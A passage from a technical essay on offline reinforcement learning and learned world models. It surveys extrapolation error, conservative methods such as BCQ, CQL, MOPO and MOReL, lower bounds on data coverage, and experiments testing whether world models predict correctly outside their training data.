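The error also spreads to A. The update moves A's estimate to $0.5+0.9\times6.8=6.62$, so the learner now overestimates A by 1.62, even though its data on A is perfect. If the learner keeps its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each action, the error stops growing there, because nothing changes the entry for B. In a neural network, the same parameters produce all the estimates, so raising A's can raise B's. If the network always puts B 10% above A, A's estimate settles at 50, ten times its true value. If it always puts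 B 20% above A, each update multiplies A's estimate by 1.08 and adds 0.5, so the estimate grows without limit.

An agent that could act would try B, receive 0.3 and lower its estimate. The two-arm agent had the opposite problem because its estimate was so low that it never tried the arm. An offline agent can't correct either kind of error, and maximization makes overestimates more dangerous.

### Extrapolation error

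Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and demonstrated it in simulated robots. In their main experiments, an algorithm called DDPG learned to control Hopper, a one-legged robot, from data that another DDPG agent had generated. They used three datasets:

- "Final buffer" held the million steps of another agent's training, with a lot of random noise in the actions to provide broad coverage.
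- In "concurrent", two agents trained at the same time on identical data, but only one of them chose the actions.
- "Imitation" held a million steps from an agent that had already finished training.

In all three cases, the offline learner did much worse than the agent that generated the data. In the concurrent experiment the gap was large in every trial, although both agents used the same algorithm on the same data. The offline learner's value estimates were unstable or diverged. Even when it learned from an expert, it soon switched to actions the expert had not taken, because it overestimated their value. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported that on Atari games, too, the offline algorithms of the time mostly did worse than the policy that had collected their data.

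The 2018 paper also gives a much smaller example, with two states, two actions and no neural network. "Go" earns 1 in the first state and leads to the second, where "return" earns 0 and leads back. The data contain only these two transitions, which are the best possible behavior. The learner estimates the value of an unrecorded state-action pair from records of the same action in similar states. It has one record of each action, so it gives each action the same value in both states. With $\gamma=0.9$, these values are 5.26 for "go" and 4.74 for "return". They are exact for the recorded pairs, but they lead the learner to choose "go" in both states, and "go" earns nothing in the second.

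Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that if the learner stores its values in a table, Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the correct values for a modified world. In that world, a recorded state-action pair leads to each next state as often as it did in the data, and an unrecorded pair ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value in the table. The estimate for an untried action therefore stays where the programmer set it, just as copy and switch keep their prior odds.

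### The tandem experiments

In 1963 the psychologists Held and Hein coupled the movements of two young animals. Both saw the same things, but only one controlled where they went, and only that one developed adequate vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment with pairs of neural networks trained on 57 Atari games. In each pair, the active network played for 200 million steps. The passive network started from different random weights and trained on the same batches of the active network's data in the same order.

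The passive network generally failed to learn from data that were sufficient for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two networks gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of the states in the data, averaged over the games. Their value estimates tended to be similar for actions that the active network usually took, and less similar for other actions. In about 12 games the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training continued.

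The three-action example suggests that repeated updates might cause the error, since they feed overestimates back into the learner's targets. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on the active network's targets. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but its performance improved only a little. So the updates amplify the error but are not its main cause.

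In a harder test, Ostrovski and colleagues trained a network, copied it, and froze the original. The original continued to play, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy began with a good policy and received data from that same policy, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. The same happened when it learned by regression on the total rewards that followed each recorded action, with no estimates among the targets. Its error on the recorded behavior became small, but its own play became very poor. This resembles on-policy value convergence, but the copy played poorly because it then acted on its estimates for the rare actions.

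Other variations support this explanation. The passive network did better when the active one took more random actions, but not when the game itself randomly repeated actions, which added noise without adding new choices. Training longer on the same data made the passive network worse. The gap between the two networks shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive network's data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did.

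On small control tasks, the gap between the active and passive networks was smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones. When the passive network shared all the active network's layers except the last, and trained only that one, it performed as well as the active network. In another variation, the passive network learned to reproduce the active network's estimates for all actions, including those not taken. This made the gap much smaller and closed it completely in some games, but it remained in a few others.

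### Staying near the data

The most direct remedy is to restrict the policy to actions that resemble recorded ones. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, trains a second network to generate actions like those in the data. It samples several, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ imitates the data if it takes one sample and makes no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of samples and the size of the adjustments grow without limit. On expert data, larger adjustments lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable, as one would expect if unfamiliar actions caused the failure.

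Suppose the environment is deterministic and the dataset includes an action from every nonterminal state that its transitions lead to. Then tabular Q-learning that maximizes only over recorded actions is guaranteed to find the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. This policy does at least as well as the recorded behavior from any state in the data, and it can do better by combining parts of different recordings. In the simulated robot tasks, BCQ matched or exceeded the data-collecting policy every time, even when that policy took random actions 30% of the time and added noise to the rest.

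Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the choice of actions open and change the estimates. Their method, CQL, adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of actions the learner's policy favors and raises those of recorded actions. In a table, the update for action $a$ becomes

$$Q(s,a)=\text{usual target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

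where $\pi$ is the learner's policy, $\beta$ is the share of each action in the recordings and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha=0.1$, an action that makes up 1% of the recordings but half of the policy's choices loses 4.9. An action that makes up 90% of the recordings and the other half of the choices gains 0.04.

CQL often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier methods. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\alpha$, the learner's estimate of its policy's value is no higher than the true value, with high probability. The estimate for an individual action can still be too high. The proof also assumes that every action appears at least once in every recorded state. If an action never appears in a state, $\beta$ is zero and the formula divides by zero. In a table, nothing then stops the action's estimate from falling forever. In a network,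 all the estimates share parameters, so the recorded actions limit the fall, and the final value depends on how the network generalizes.

### Penalties for uncertainty

A learner can also build a model of the world from the data, practice in the model, and treat the model's predictions with suspicion where data are scarce. MOPO, the method that Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced, subtracts a penalty from the reward:

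$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action. If the bound is correct and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalized return in the model cannot exceed its true return. The penalty required by the theory is large. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, $\lambda$ is 99, so an error bound of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.99, nearly the maximum reward for a step.

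The guarantee depends on knowing how wrong the model could be about actions missing from the data. In practice, $u$ usually measures how much several models trained on the same data disagree, as the chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. This works if the models extrapolate differently, but they can also agree and all be wrong. If five models each learned "copy" from a stream that opens with 1, they would agree perfectly about the branch that opens with 0, so the penalty there would be zero even if "switch" were true.

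*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a sharp cutoff between known state-action pairs, for which the method can guarantee an accurate model, and unknown ones. In the learner's model, an unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, which gives the lowest possible reward forever. HALT works like the hell in a dogmatic prior, but here the designers want the learner to keep to known pairs, as with the pessimistic universal agent.

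As the dataset grows, errors on the known pairs disappear, and what remains depends on $T$, the time at which the best policy would first take an unknown action. Kidambi and colleagues bound the remaining loss by

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbf E\big[\gamma^T\big],$$

where rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 0.1 if the best policy stays on familiar ground for 50 steps. If its very first action is unknown, the bound is 20, the largest possible difference between two policies. They also prove that no offline method can improve much on this bound in general. In their experiments MOReL had the best result on 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, against 5 for the best earlier method.

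Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over HALT because it lets a policy take a few uncertain actions and then return to familiar states. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts their method, MOPO, for real robots. However, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) remarks that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains expert behavior.

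BCQ avoids relying on beliefs about unfamiliar actions, and the other remedies deliberately make those beliefs pessimistic. None of them gives the learner correct beliefs about such actions. If an unrecorded action is the best one, a learner using any of these methods will probably never find out.

### How much coverage is enough

*A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) gives an example in which no amount of data helps. State A gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B, which gives a reward of $r$ at every step forever. The data contain only the transition from A to B, repeated any number of times. They include no reward from B, so no method can determine $r$ or the value of either state.

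This needs a proof because the example meets two conditions that are enough for accurate prediction everywhere in ordinary regression. The learner knows that values are a linear function of given features (numbers that describe each state), and the data cover all the features, here just one. An offline learner still cannot predict accurately everywhere, because the records contain rewards and next states but not values, and the value of A depends on rewards in B.

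Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove a related result for tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$. Even when the values of every policy are linear in $d$ features and the data cover all $d$ features equally well, estimating a policy's value can take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples.

In this construction, one state at each step never appears in the data, and its features are a combination of those of the recorded states. With $d=20$, its value is $\sqrt{10}$ times theirs, so an error in their values grows by the same factor when the learner extrapolates to it. After ten steps the error has grown by a factor of 100,000. The learner has to determine whether a policy is worth 0 or 1 using only the rewards at the last step, which are positive with probability either 0.5 or 0.500005. Distinguishing between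 these probabilities takes roughly ten billion samples.

Covering the states themselves solves part of the problem. Researchers measure this coverage with the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often any policy would visit a state-action pair and how often the pair occurs in the data. If the coefficient is finite, the data include every pair that any policy could reach. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the learner can still need at least about $S^{1/3}$ samples in a world with $S$ states, even if the coefficient is at most 16 and the learner has narrowed the possible value functions to two.

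Their example has a choice between a safe action, worth as much as a 3/8 chance of a prize, and a risky action that leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states. In one version of the world, the group contains half of the intermediate states, and each leads to the prize with probability 1/4. In the other, it contains a quarter of them, and each leads to the prize with probability 1/2. The data sample all intermediate states equally, so the prize follows one in eight of them in both versions. The states outside the group balance the other outcomes in the same way, and the data never include the one reward that would distinguish the versions.

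Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage. The data include states that no policy could reach, and the learner cannot easily tell them from the states that matter. To do so, it has to find states that appear more than once in the data, which takes many samples if there are many states. In a finite world with a finite coefficient, though, a learner with enough data can always find the best policy. The result limits how quickly a learner can succeed, while the example of Amortila and colleagues rules out success altogether.

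### Results in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have largely moved on from D4RL, the set of tasks on which they tested CQL, MOPO and MOReL. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes it as saturated since 2024. Recent papers mostly use OGBench, a harder benchmark in which simulated robots walk through mazes or handle objects. According to *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), OGBench tests stitching, unfamiliar goals, long tasks and learning from poor data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes the version for ordinary offline learning, which has a standard set of 50 tasks and gives the recordings new reward labels for each task's goal.

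Staying near the recorded behavior is still common. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) starts from four established methods, including TD3+BC and ReBRAC, which combine value maximization with imitation, and IQL, which learns values without using its estimates for unrecorded actions.

Newer methods do much better than IQL on many of the tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100. The maze results come from *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduces ALBUM, and the cube results come from *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026), which introduces ReBF. FQL is a method from 2025.

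| Tasks | IQL | FQL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze (5 goals) | 53 | 79 | 90 (ALBUM) |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze (5 goals) | 4 | 9 | 28 (ALBUM) |
| Robot arm, two cubes (4 tasks) | 7 | 31 | 74 (ReBF) |

Pure imitation scores only 11 in the large maze, so the best methods do much more than copy the recordings. The ReBF scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best point in each training run. Finding that point requires testing the policy in the environment, which a strictly offline learner cannot do.

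The averages combine very different scores. In the giant maze, ALBUM scores 76 for one goal and 0 for another, while ReBRAC scores 16 and 34 for the same two goals. On the hardest of the four cube tasks, ReBF scores only 25. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares thirteen methods on another maze, and their overall scores range from 4 to 71. When one method succeeds where another fails on the same data, missing data cannot fully explain the failure.

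High scores are also weak evidence of accurate beliefs about unrecorded actions. A policy scores well if it chooses good actions, even if the predictions behind it are badly wrong about every action it avoids. OGBench includes "noisy" datasets, whose random actions improve coverage but make the recorded behavior worse, and the scores on these also measure only the resulting policy. Tests of learned world models measure the accuracy of predictions about unrecorded actions more directly.

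### What applies to an ideal inductor

The tandem effect would not occur in a pair of ideal inductors. An ideal inductor's beliefs depend only on its prior and its data, so an active and a passive copy that received the same data would agree about everything, including actions that neither had tried. Inductors with different priors could disagree about untried actions, as networks with different starting weights do. But ideal inductors would not collapse as the copied networks did, because a Bayesian does not forget what it has learned about rare actions when it sees more of the common ones.

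An ideal learner could also have learned a great deal from the Atari data. If the active network had explored in 1% of its steps and chosen evenly among 18 actions, the maximum, each action would have occurred at least 110,000 times on average in 200 million steps, though not in every situation. When an agent with a universal mixture explores, its total error for every action is bounded. The passive networks' errors on rare actions, which worsened with more training, therefore mostly reflect how neural networks generalize.

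Maximization also harms a Bayesian learner less. In the three-action example, an ideal Bayesian would average B's possible values by their posterior weights rather than guess 6.8 or 2.8 at random. If that average was 4.8, it would choose A. More generally, if worlds occurred as often as the prior implies, the action with the highest posterior average would be worth what the learner expected, on average. An unsuitable prior can still make the learner overestimate an unrecorded action, and the learner cannot discover the mistake offline.

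The lower bounds, however, hold for every algorithm, including ideal inductors. In Wang and colleagues' construction, a prior that favors simplicity would probably give more weight to a probability of exactly 0.5 than to 0.500005. The inductor would then be right from the start if the simpler hypothesis was true, and otherwise wrong until it had seen billions of samples. In Amortila and colleagues' example, the inductor would assign the reward in state B the same probabilities after infinitely many records as at the start, unless a law it had learned from the recorded transitions also covered state B.

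## Experiments on what learned world models predict outside their data

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what follows from a state and an action. The state can be a video frame, a list of positions or a written description. As in AIXI's mixture, the action is an input, so a researcher can give the model an action absent from its training data and compare the prediction with what really happens. The scores of offline learners do not measure the accuracy of such predictions.

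### Checking a prediction about an untaken action

The usual test of a world model withholds something from training, such as an action, a region of the world, a range of speeds or a combination of familiar objects. A stricter test changes something in a situation that has already occurred. A recording shows only one outcome of each situation, but a simulator can save its state, run forward with the recorded action, then return to the saved state and run with a different action. The second run shows what would have happened, at least in the simulated world.

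*Twin Rollouts* (2026) proposes such a test for interactive video models, which generate a video frame by frame while a user supplies actions. It notes that nearly all evaluations of these models check only how well they continue the video they are already generating. The test creates two branches that have the same past and random noise but different actions from some point on. If opening a door in one branch also changes the color of a distant car, the change must be an error, because the noise cannot explain it.

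A good result on withheld cases means little until we know what those cases share with the training data.

### Known controls in an unfamiliar region

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) built Dreamer 4, an agent with a world model of the video game Minecraft. Their data were 2,541 hours of video of people playing, with every mouse and keyboard action recorded. To find out how many action labels the model needs, they trained it on all the video but hid most of the actions. They then gave it new recordings with the players' actions and compared the next 16 frames it generated (0.8 seconds) with the real ones. They scaled two standard measures of image similarity, PSNR and SSIM, so that a model trained without labels scores 0% and one trained with all the labels scores 100%. Ten hours of labels gave 53% on PSNR and 75% on SSIM. A hundred hours,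 about 4% of the video, gave 85% and 100%.

In a harder test, the model received action labels only for the Overworld, Minecraft's landscape of forests, deserts and oceans. The training video also included the game's two other regions, but without action labels. These are the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks, and the End, which has yellow blocks and black towers. On recordings from these two regions, the model scored 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM.

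The keys do the same thing in all three regions, and the unlabeled video showed what moving and turning look like in the Nether, so the model only had to connect the two. When Hafner and colleagues left out the Nether videos, it generated poor video from Nether starting frames. The model could therefore apply what it had learned about the controls to a new region, but it had to learn the region's appearance from data. An ideal inductor could make the same inference, since a rule under which the keys do something different in the Nether is longer than one without that exception.

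These scores concern moves that players really made. To test other behavior, Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside each model, starting from a real frame and attempting 16 tasks such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4 and 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis soon filled the scene with large structures that nobody had built. It behaved as if it were predicting the player's actions instead of taking them as given. People who place a few blocks often keep building, so the structures may be a fair guess about a typical video, but they are wrong for a player who has stopped.

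Dreamer 4's design guards against related confusions. The same network also learns to choose actions for a given task, but it cannot use the task when it predicts what happens in the world. Otherwise it might learn that people who are looking for diamonds tend to find them. Half of the training clips show a player completing a task, and Hafner and colleagues exclude these clips when they train the predictions. If players fall in half their attempts to jump a gap but the excluded clips show only successful jumps, a model trained on them would predict that every jump succeeds.

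The agent then practiced entirely inside its world model. In the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation learner based on a large pretrained model made the pickaxe in 11% and never found a diamond. The predictions were therefore good enough to improve on imitation, though training also penalized the agent for departing far from recorded behavior, as many offline methods do.

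A model's ability to predict an action's effects outside its training data can depend on how it receives the action. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) tests video models on a two-armed robot they have not seen. Ctrl-World, an existing model, produced frozen or corrupted video, while a model that receives each action as an image of the robot's movement handled the new robot well. A picture of a gripper closing around a cup means much the same for any robot, unlike a list of joint angles, whose meaning differs between robots.

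High visual quality is poor evidence that a model responds correctly to actions. In *WorldMark* (2026), a benchmark of interactive video models, the model with the best visual quality came last in moving the viewpoint in the direction the user chose. Some models followed commands to move almost perfectly but barely responded to commands to turn. Redrawing the scenes in an artistic style made every model's world less consistent but left the models' responses to actions largely intact, much as the controls kept working after the change of region in Minecraft.

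### New speeds and new combinations

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) found a sharp limit in a much simpler world, using simulated videos of one or two balls that obey the laws of mechanics exactly. A network saw the first three frames, which are enough to determine a ball's velocity, and generated the rest. The videos included no actions, so the test varied the starting state instead.

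In the easiest task, a single ball keeps moving at constant velocity. After training on 3 million videos, a network with 310 million parameters had an average velocity error of 0.012 on new videos within the training range of sizes and speeds. Measuring velocity itself introduces an error of 0.010, so this is nearly perfect. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times larger. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a smaller network, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

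When the training videos contained only very slow and very fast balls, the speed of a medium-speed ball tended to drift toward one of the two familiar speeds. The networks handled speeds between those in the training data correctly only when the gap was small. In the collision task, they did well on untrained pairs of speeds that lay between trained pairs, but badly on pairs outside the trained region.

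Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks imitate the most similar training example rather than learning a general law. In one experiment, every ball in the training videos was red and every square was blue. When the network was given the first frames of a red square, it generated a continuation in which the square turned into a ball. The same kind of change happened in all 1,400 test cases. The rules "objects keep their shape" and "red objects are balls" fit every training video equally well, so more such videos would not have helped. People know which rule is right because they have seen red objects of many shapes.

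The networks were better at combining familiar elements. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene contained four of eight types of object, which allows 70 combinations, and ten of these never appeared in training. People judged that 67% of the largest network's videos of the ten new combinations looked physically impossible after it trained on 6 combinations, 18% after 30 and 10% after 60. For familiar combinations, the rate was 2% or 3%.

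The set of 6 combinations already contained every interaction between two types of object, but the network trained on it still failed in two thirds of the new scenes, and it needed to see many more combinations to do better. Larger sets also had more videos, but that alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the network did equally well on familiar combinations when trained on the smallest set.

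*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites a 2026 evaluation in which larger video models still failed to extrapolate basic mechanics and instead imitated the nearest training example. The paper's own experiments show that the internal states of such models distinguish plausible from implausible physics even when the videos they generate break the same laws. A network can therefore contain information that would improve its predictions but not use it.

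### Detours in Manhattan

A network that only predicts sequences can contain an implicit world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The training data included no map. One network trained on shortest routes still found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting point and destination, and nearly 100% of the next turns it predicted were legal.

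Legal next moves are weak evidence that a network has learned a correct map. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are seldom full. A more demanding test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on this test, compared with 1 for a network with a correct map.

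Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one and let the network continue from there. The table gives the share of rides that still reached the destination by a legal route.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

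Shortest routes never contain detours, so a network can predict them accurately and still be wrong about what follows a detour. In the same way, accurate predictions during a run of ones don't show what a predictor would expect after the run is broken. The second network was trained on random walks, which contain wrong turns of every kind, so its training data effectively included exploration.

The network that handled detours better also had more data, 4.7 billion tokens (units of text) against 120 million, but this probably matters less. A third network, trained on 1.7 billion tokens of nearly shortest routes with few mistakes to recover from, still completed almost no rides when 10% of its turns were detours. The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as researchers replaced its intended moves with others, while one trained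 on synthetic games continued almost perfectly.

Even the network trained on random walks lacked a fully coherent map. It scored only 0.50 on the test with two routes to the same place, and the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its directions contained impossible streets. It was still robust to most detours because its training data had broad coverage.

### Orbits and the law behind them

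A later experiment examined the gap between learning a pattern and learning the law that produces it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit. They then trained it further to report the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers.

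Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. When the search used answers from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

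The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. Someone who knew Newton's law and saw only the orbit could work out the planet's acceleration, but would have to guess its mass and therefore the force. That might explain large errors in the network's answers, but not why the apparent dependence on distance changes from sample to sample.

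In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to the network's design. The 2025 network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated initial code, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbors, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use.

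With 100 past positions, the network represented orbits as ellipses, as Johannes Kepler did. The researchers could read off the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal state with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, and the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. With only two positions, they could read off the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, and the dimensions of the ellipse with about 0.9. Two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's law but not to fit an ellipse by geometry alone.

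The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions over long periods, because averaging over many positions reduces the effect of noise. Choosing the more accurate predictor would therefore have meant choosing the network that represented the force less well. If an asteroid hits a planet and changes its velocity, Newton's law still gives the right path from the new position and velocity, but an ellipse fitted mostly to positions from before the collision gives the wrong one. A dataset of undisturbed orbits does not penalize this error. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model of the mechanism would generalize better to such cases.

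Their simulated suns all have the same mass, so a planet's acceleration depends only on its position. This avoids the difficulty in the 2025 test but also makes the law easier to find.

### Predicting the effects of interventions

A model can predict the next state well and still misjudge how an action contributed to it. For example, if a robot moves a cup by one centimeter while the street scene around it changes in many ways, a forecast that gets every other change right but leaves the cup in place would match almost all of the next image and still miss the action's effect.

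*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) therefore trains a model on effects directly. Resani and Shi run a simulator twice from the same saved state, once with an action and once with a reference action, and train the model to predict the difference. This objective reduced the error in predicted physical effects by 13.5% on natural sequences of actions and by about 20% in other tests with altered physics, compared with a model trained on the same data without it. A model trained this way from the start became less accurate about what actually happened, but adding the objective to an already trained model avoided this loss of accuracy.

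The improvement is modest, but it shows that the ordinary objective left some available information about effects unused. The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) likewise concludes that current interactive video models still rely mainly on statistical correlations.

*CivWorldBench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the effects of interventions from written descriptions, using simulated worlds with many interacting agents. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but nearly all predicted its size worse than a baseline that always predicts no effect. A model can get the direction right and still do worse than this baseline if it greatly overestimates the effect. If the true effect is an increase of 1 and a model predicts an increase of 3, its error is 2, while the baseline's is 1. Scaling down all the predictions would not solve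 the problem, because some were too small.

Skill at ordinary forecasting did not reliably carry over to predicting the effects of interventions. GLM-5.3 was the best of the tested models at forecasting quantities, but another model was better at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect. We should expect this if forecasting depends partly on correlations that an intervention breaks.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests how well language models predict how much an untested change would improve the result of an AI research task. Access to records of earlier experiments in the same environment improved the predictions in all five environments. The rank correlation between predicted and measured gains, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for an unrelated one, rose by 0.27 on average. The predictions also beat two simple statistical methods that used the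 same records. The training data here contained the results of deliberate changes, so the model had to extend a pattern among interventions instead of inferring their effects from passive observation.

### Failures of the network and failures of the data

The successful predictions reused something the training data had covered well. The keys in the Nether were the same as in the Overworld, and the wrong turns in Manhattan resembled those in the random walks. Shared structure in the world was not enough by itself. The networks failed on fast balls, which obey the same law as slow ones, because nothing in their design or training favored the shorter rule, constant velocity at any speed, over imitating the nearest example.

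An ideal inductor would probably extrapolate correctly to fast balls, since a rule that limits the allowed speeds takes longer to write down, so that failure comes from the network. With the red square, the data fit both the rule that shapes persist and the rule that color determines shape. Neither rule is obviously much longer than the other, so the prediction of an inductor trained only on those videos would depend on its choice of universal machine. A better architecture can help with fast balls, but resolving the red square case requires different data or prior knowledge.

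### What competence implies about an agent's model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a precise version of the idea that an agent that copes well with many changes to its world must have learned something about how that world works. The agent in the proof makes one decision in an environment with several variables. It knows which intervention has occurred, such as a variable being set to a new value, but it cannot retrain. If the agent chooses optimally after every intervention of this kind and every random mixture of them, its choices almost always determine the full causal model of the variables that affect its reward.

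The mixtures make this possible. Suppose an agent has to predict, without looking, whether a lamp is on. We want to find the probability $p$ that the lamp is on if someone turns on a switch. We tell the agent that someone turns on the switch with probability $q$ and otherwise turns off the lamp directly. The lamp is then on with probability $qp$, so the agent should predict "on" only if $qp>1/2$. If its prediction changes at $q=0.625$, then $p=0.5/0.625=0.8$. We can find the other probabilities in the same way, using other mixtures.

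If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may miss weak causal links. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not influence the environment, which excludes most agents that act over many steps. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these agents.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar theorem for agents whose actions do change the world. The environment has finitely many states, its laws never change, the agent sees the full state, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals that may consist of up to $n$ steps in sequence. It achieves each goal with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. From the agent's choices alone, an algorithm can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in one state leads to another, with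 an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The algorithm offers the agent either-or goals and observes which alternative it pursues. For example, before taking an action 100 times, the agent might have to commit to one of two goals, either that the action leads to a certain state at most $k$ times or that it does so more than $k$ times. If the agent's choice changes when $k$ is near 80, the probability that the action leads to that state is about 0.8.

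For $P=0.5$ and goals of 101 steps, the bound is 0.07 for an optimal agent and 0.1 for one that succeeds half as often as possible. So even an agent that often fails needs an accurate model for longer goals. But for $P=0.01$, the bound for the optimal agent is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself. As with the merging of opinions, the guarantee can be uninformative about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the very next state need not contain information about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to less idealized conditions.

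Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents learned to achieve goals of greater length $n$, the error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The training data came from a policy that acted at random, so it included many different actions, and the experiment does not test whether an agent can learn about actions missing from its data.

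Both theorems show that a competent agent must have a model. They do not show that a predictor that fits its data will become competent. The network trained on shortest taxi routes found nearly perfect routes without a coherent map, but this does not contradict the 2025 theorem, because the network could handle only one kind of goal. Similarly, an agent that knows nothing about an arm it has never pulled must fail at some goals that involve the arm, though it may never be given those goals.

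The 2024 theorem gives a reason to doubt that passive prediction is enough. Suppose that in every recording a switch and a lamp are either both on or both off. The switch may control the lamp, or a sensor on the lamp may move the switch. A predictor can learn the probabilities of everything in the recordings and still not know what would happen if someone flipped the switch. If an agent reliably made good decisions after such interventions, its decisions would reveal which explanation is true. The recordings do not contain that information, so a training method could produce such an agent from them only by adding an assumption that happens to be right.

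Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs less causal knowledge to achieve every goal in a fixed environment than to succeed after the environment itself changes. For example, if an agent's actions always affect a switch and a lamp together, it can plan perfectly without knowing which controls the other. It will be wrong only if something other than its own actions moves the switch.
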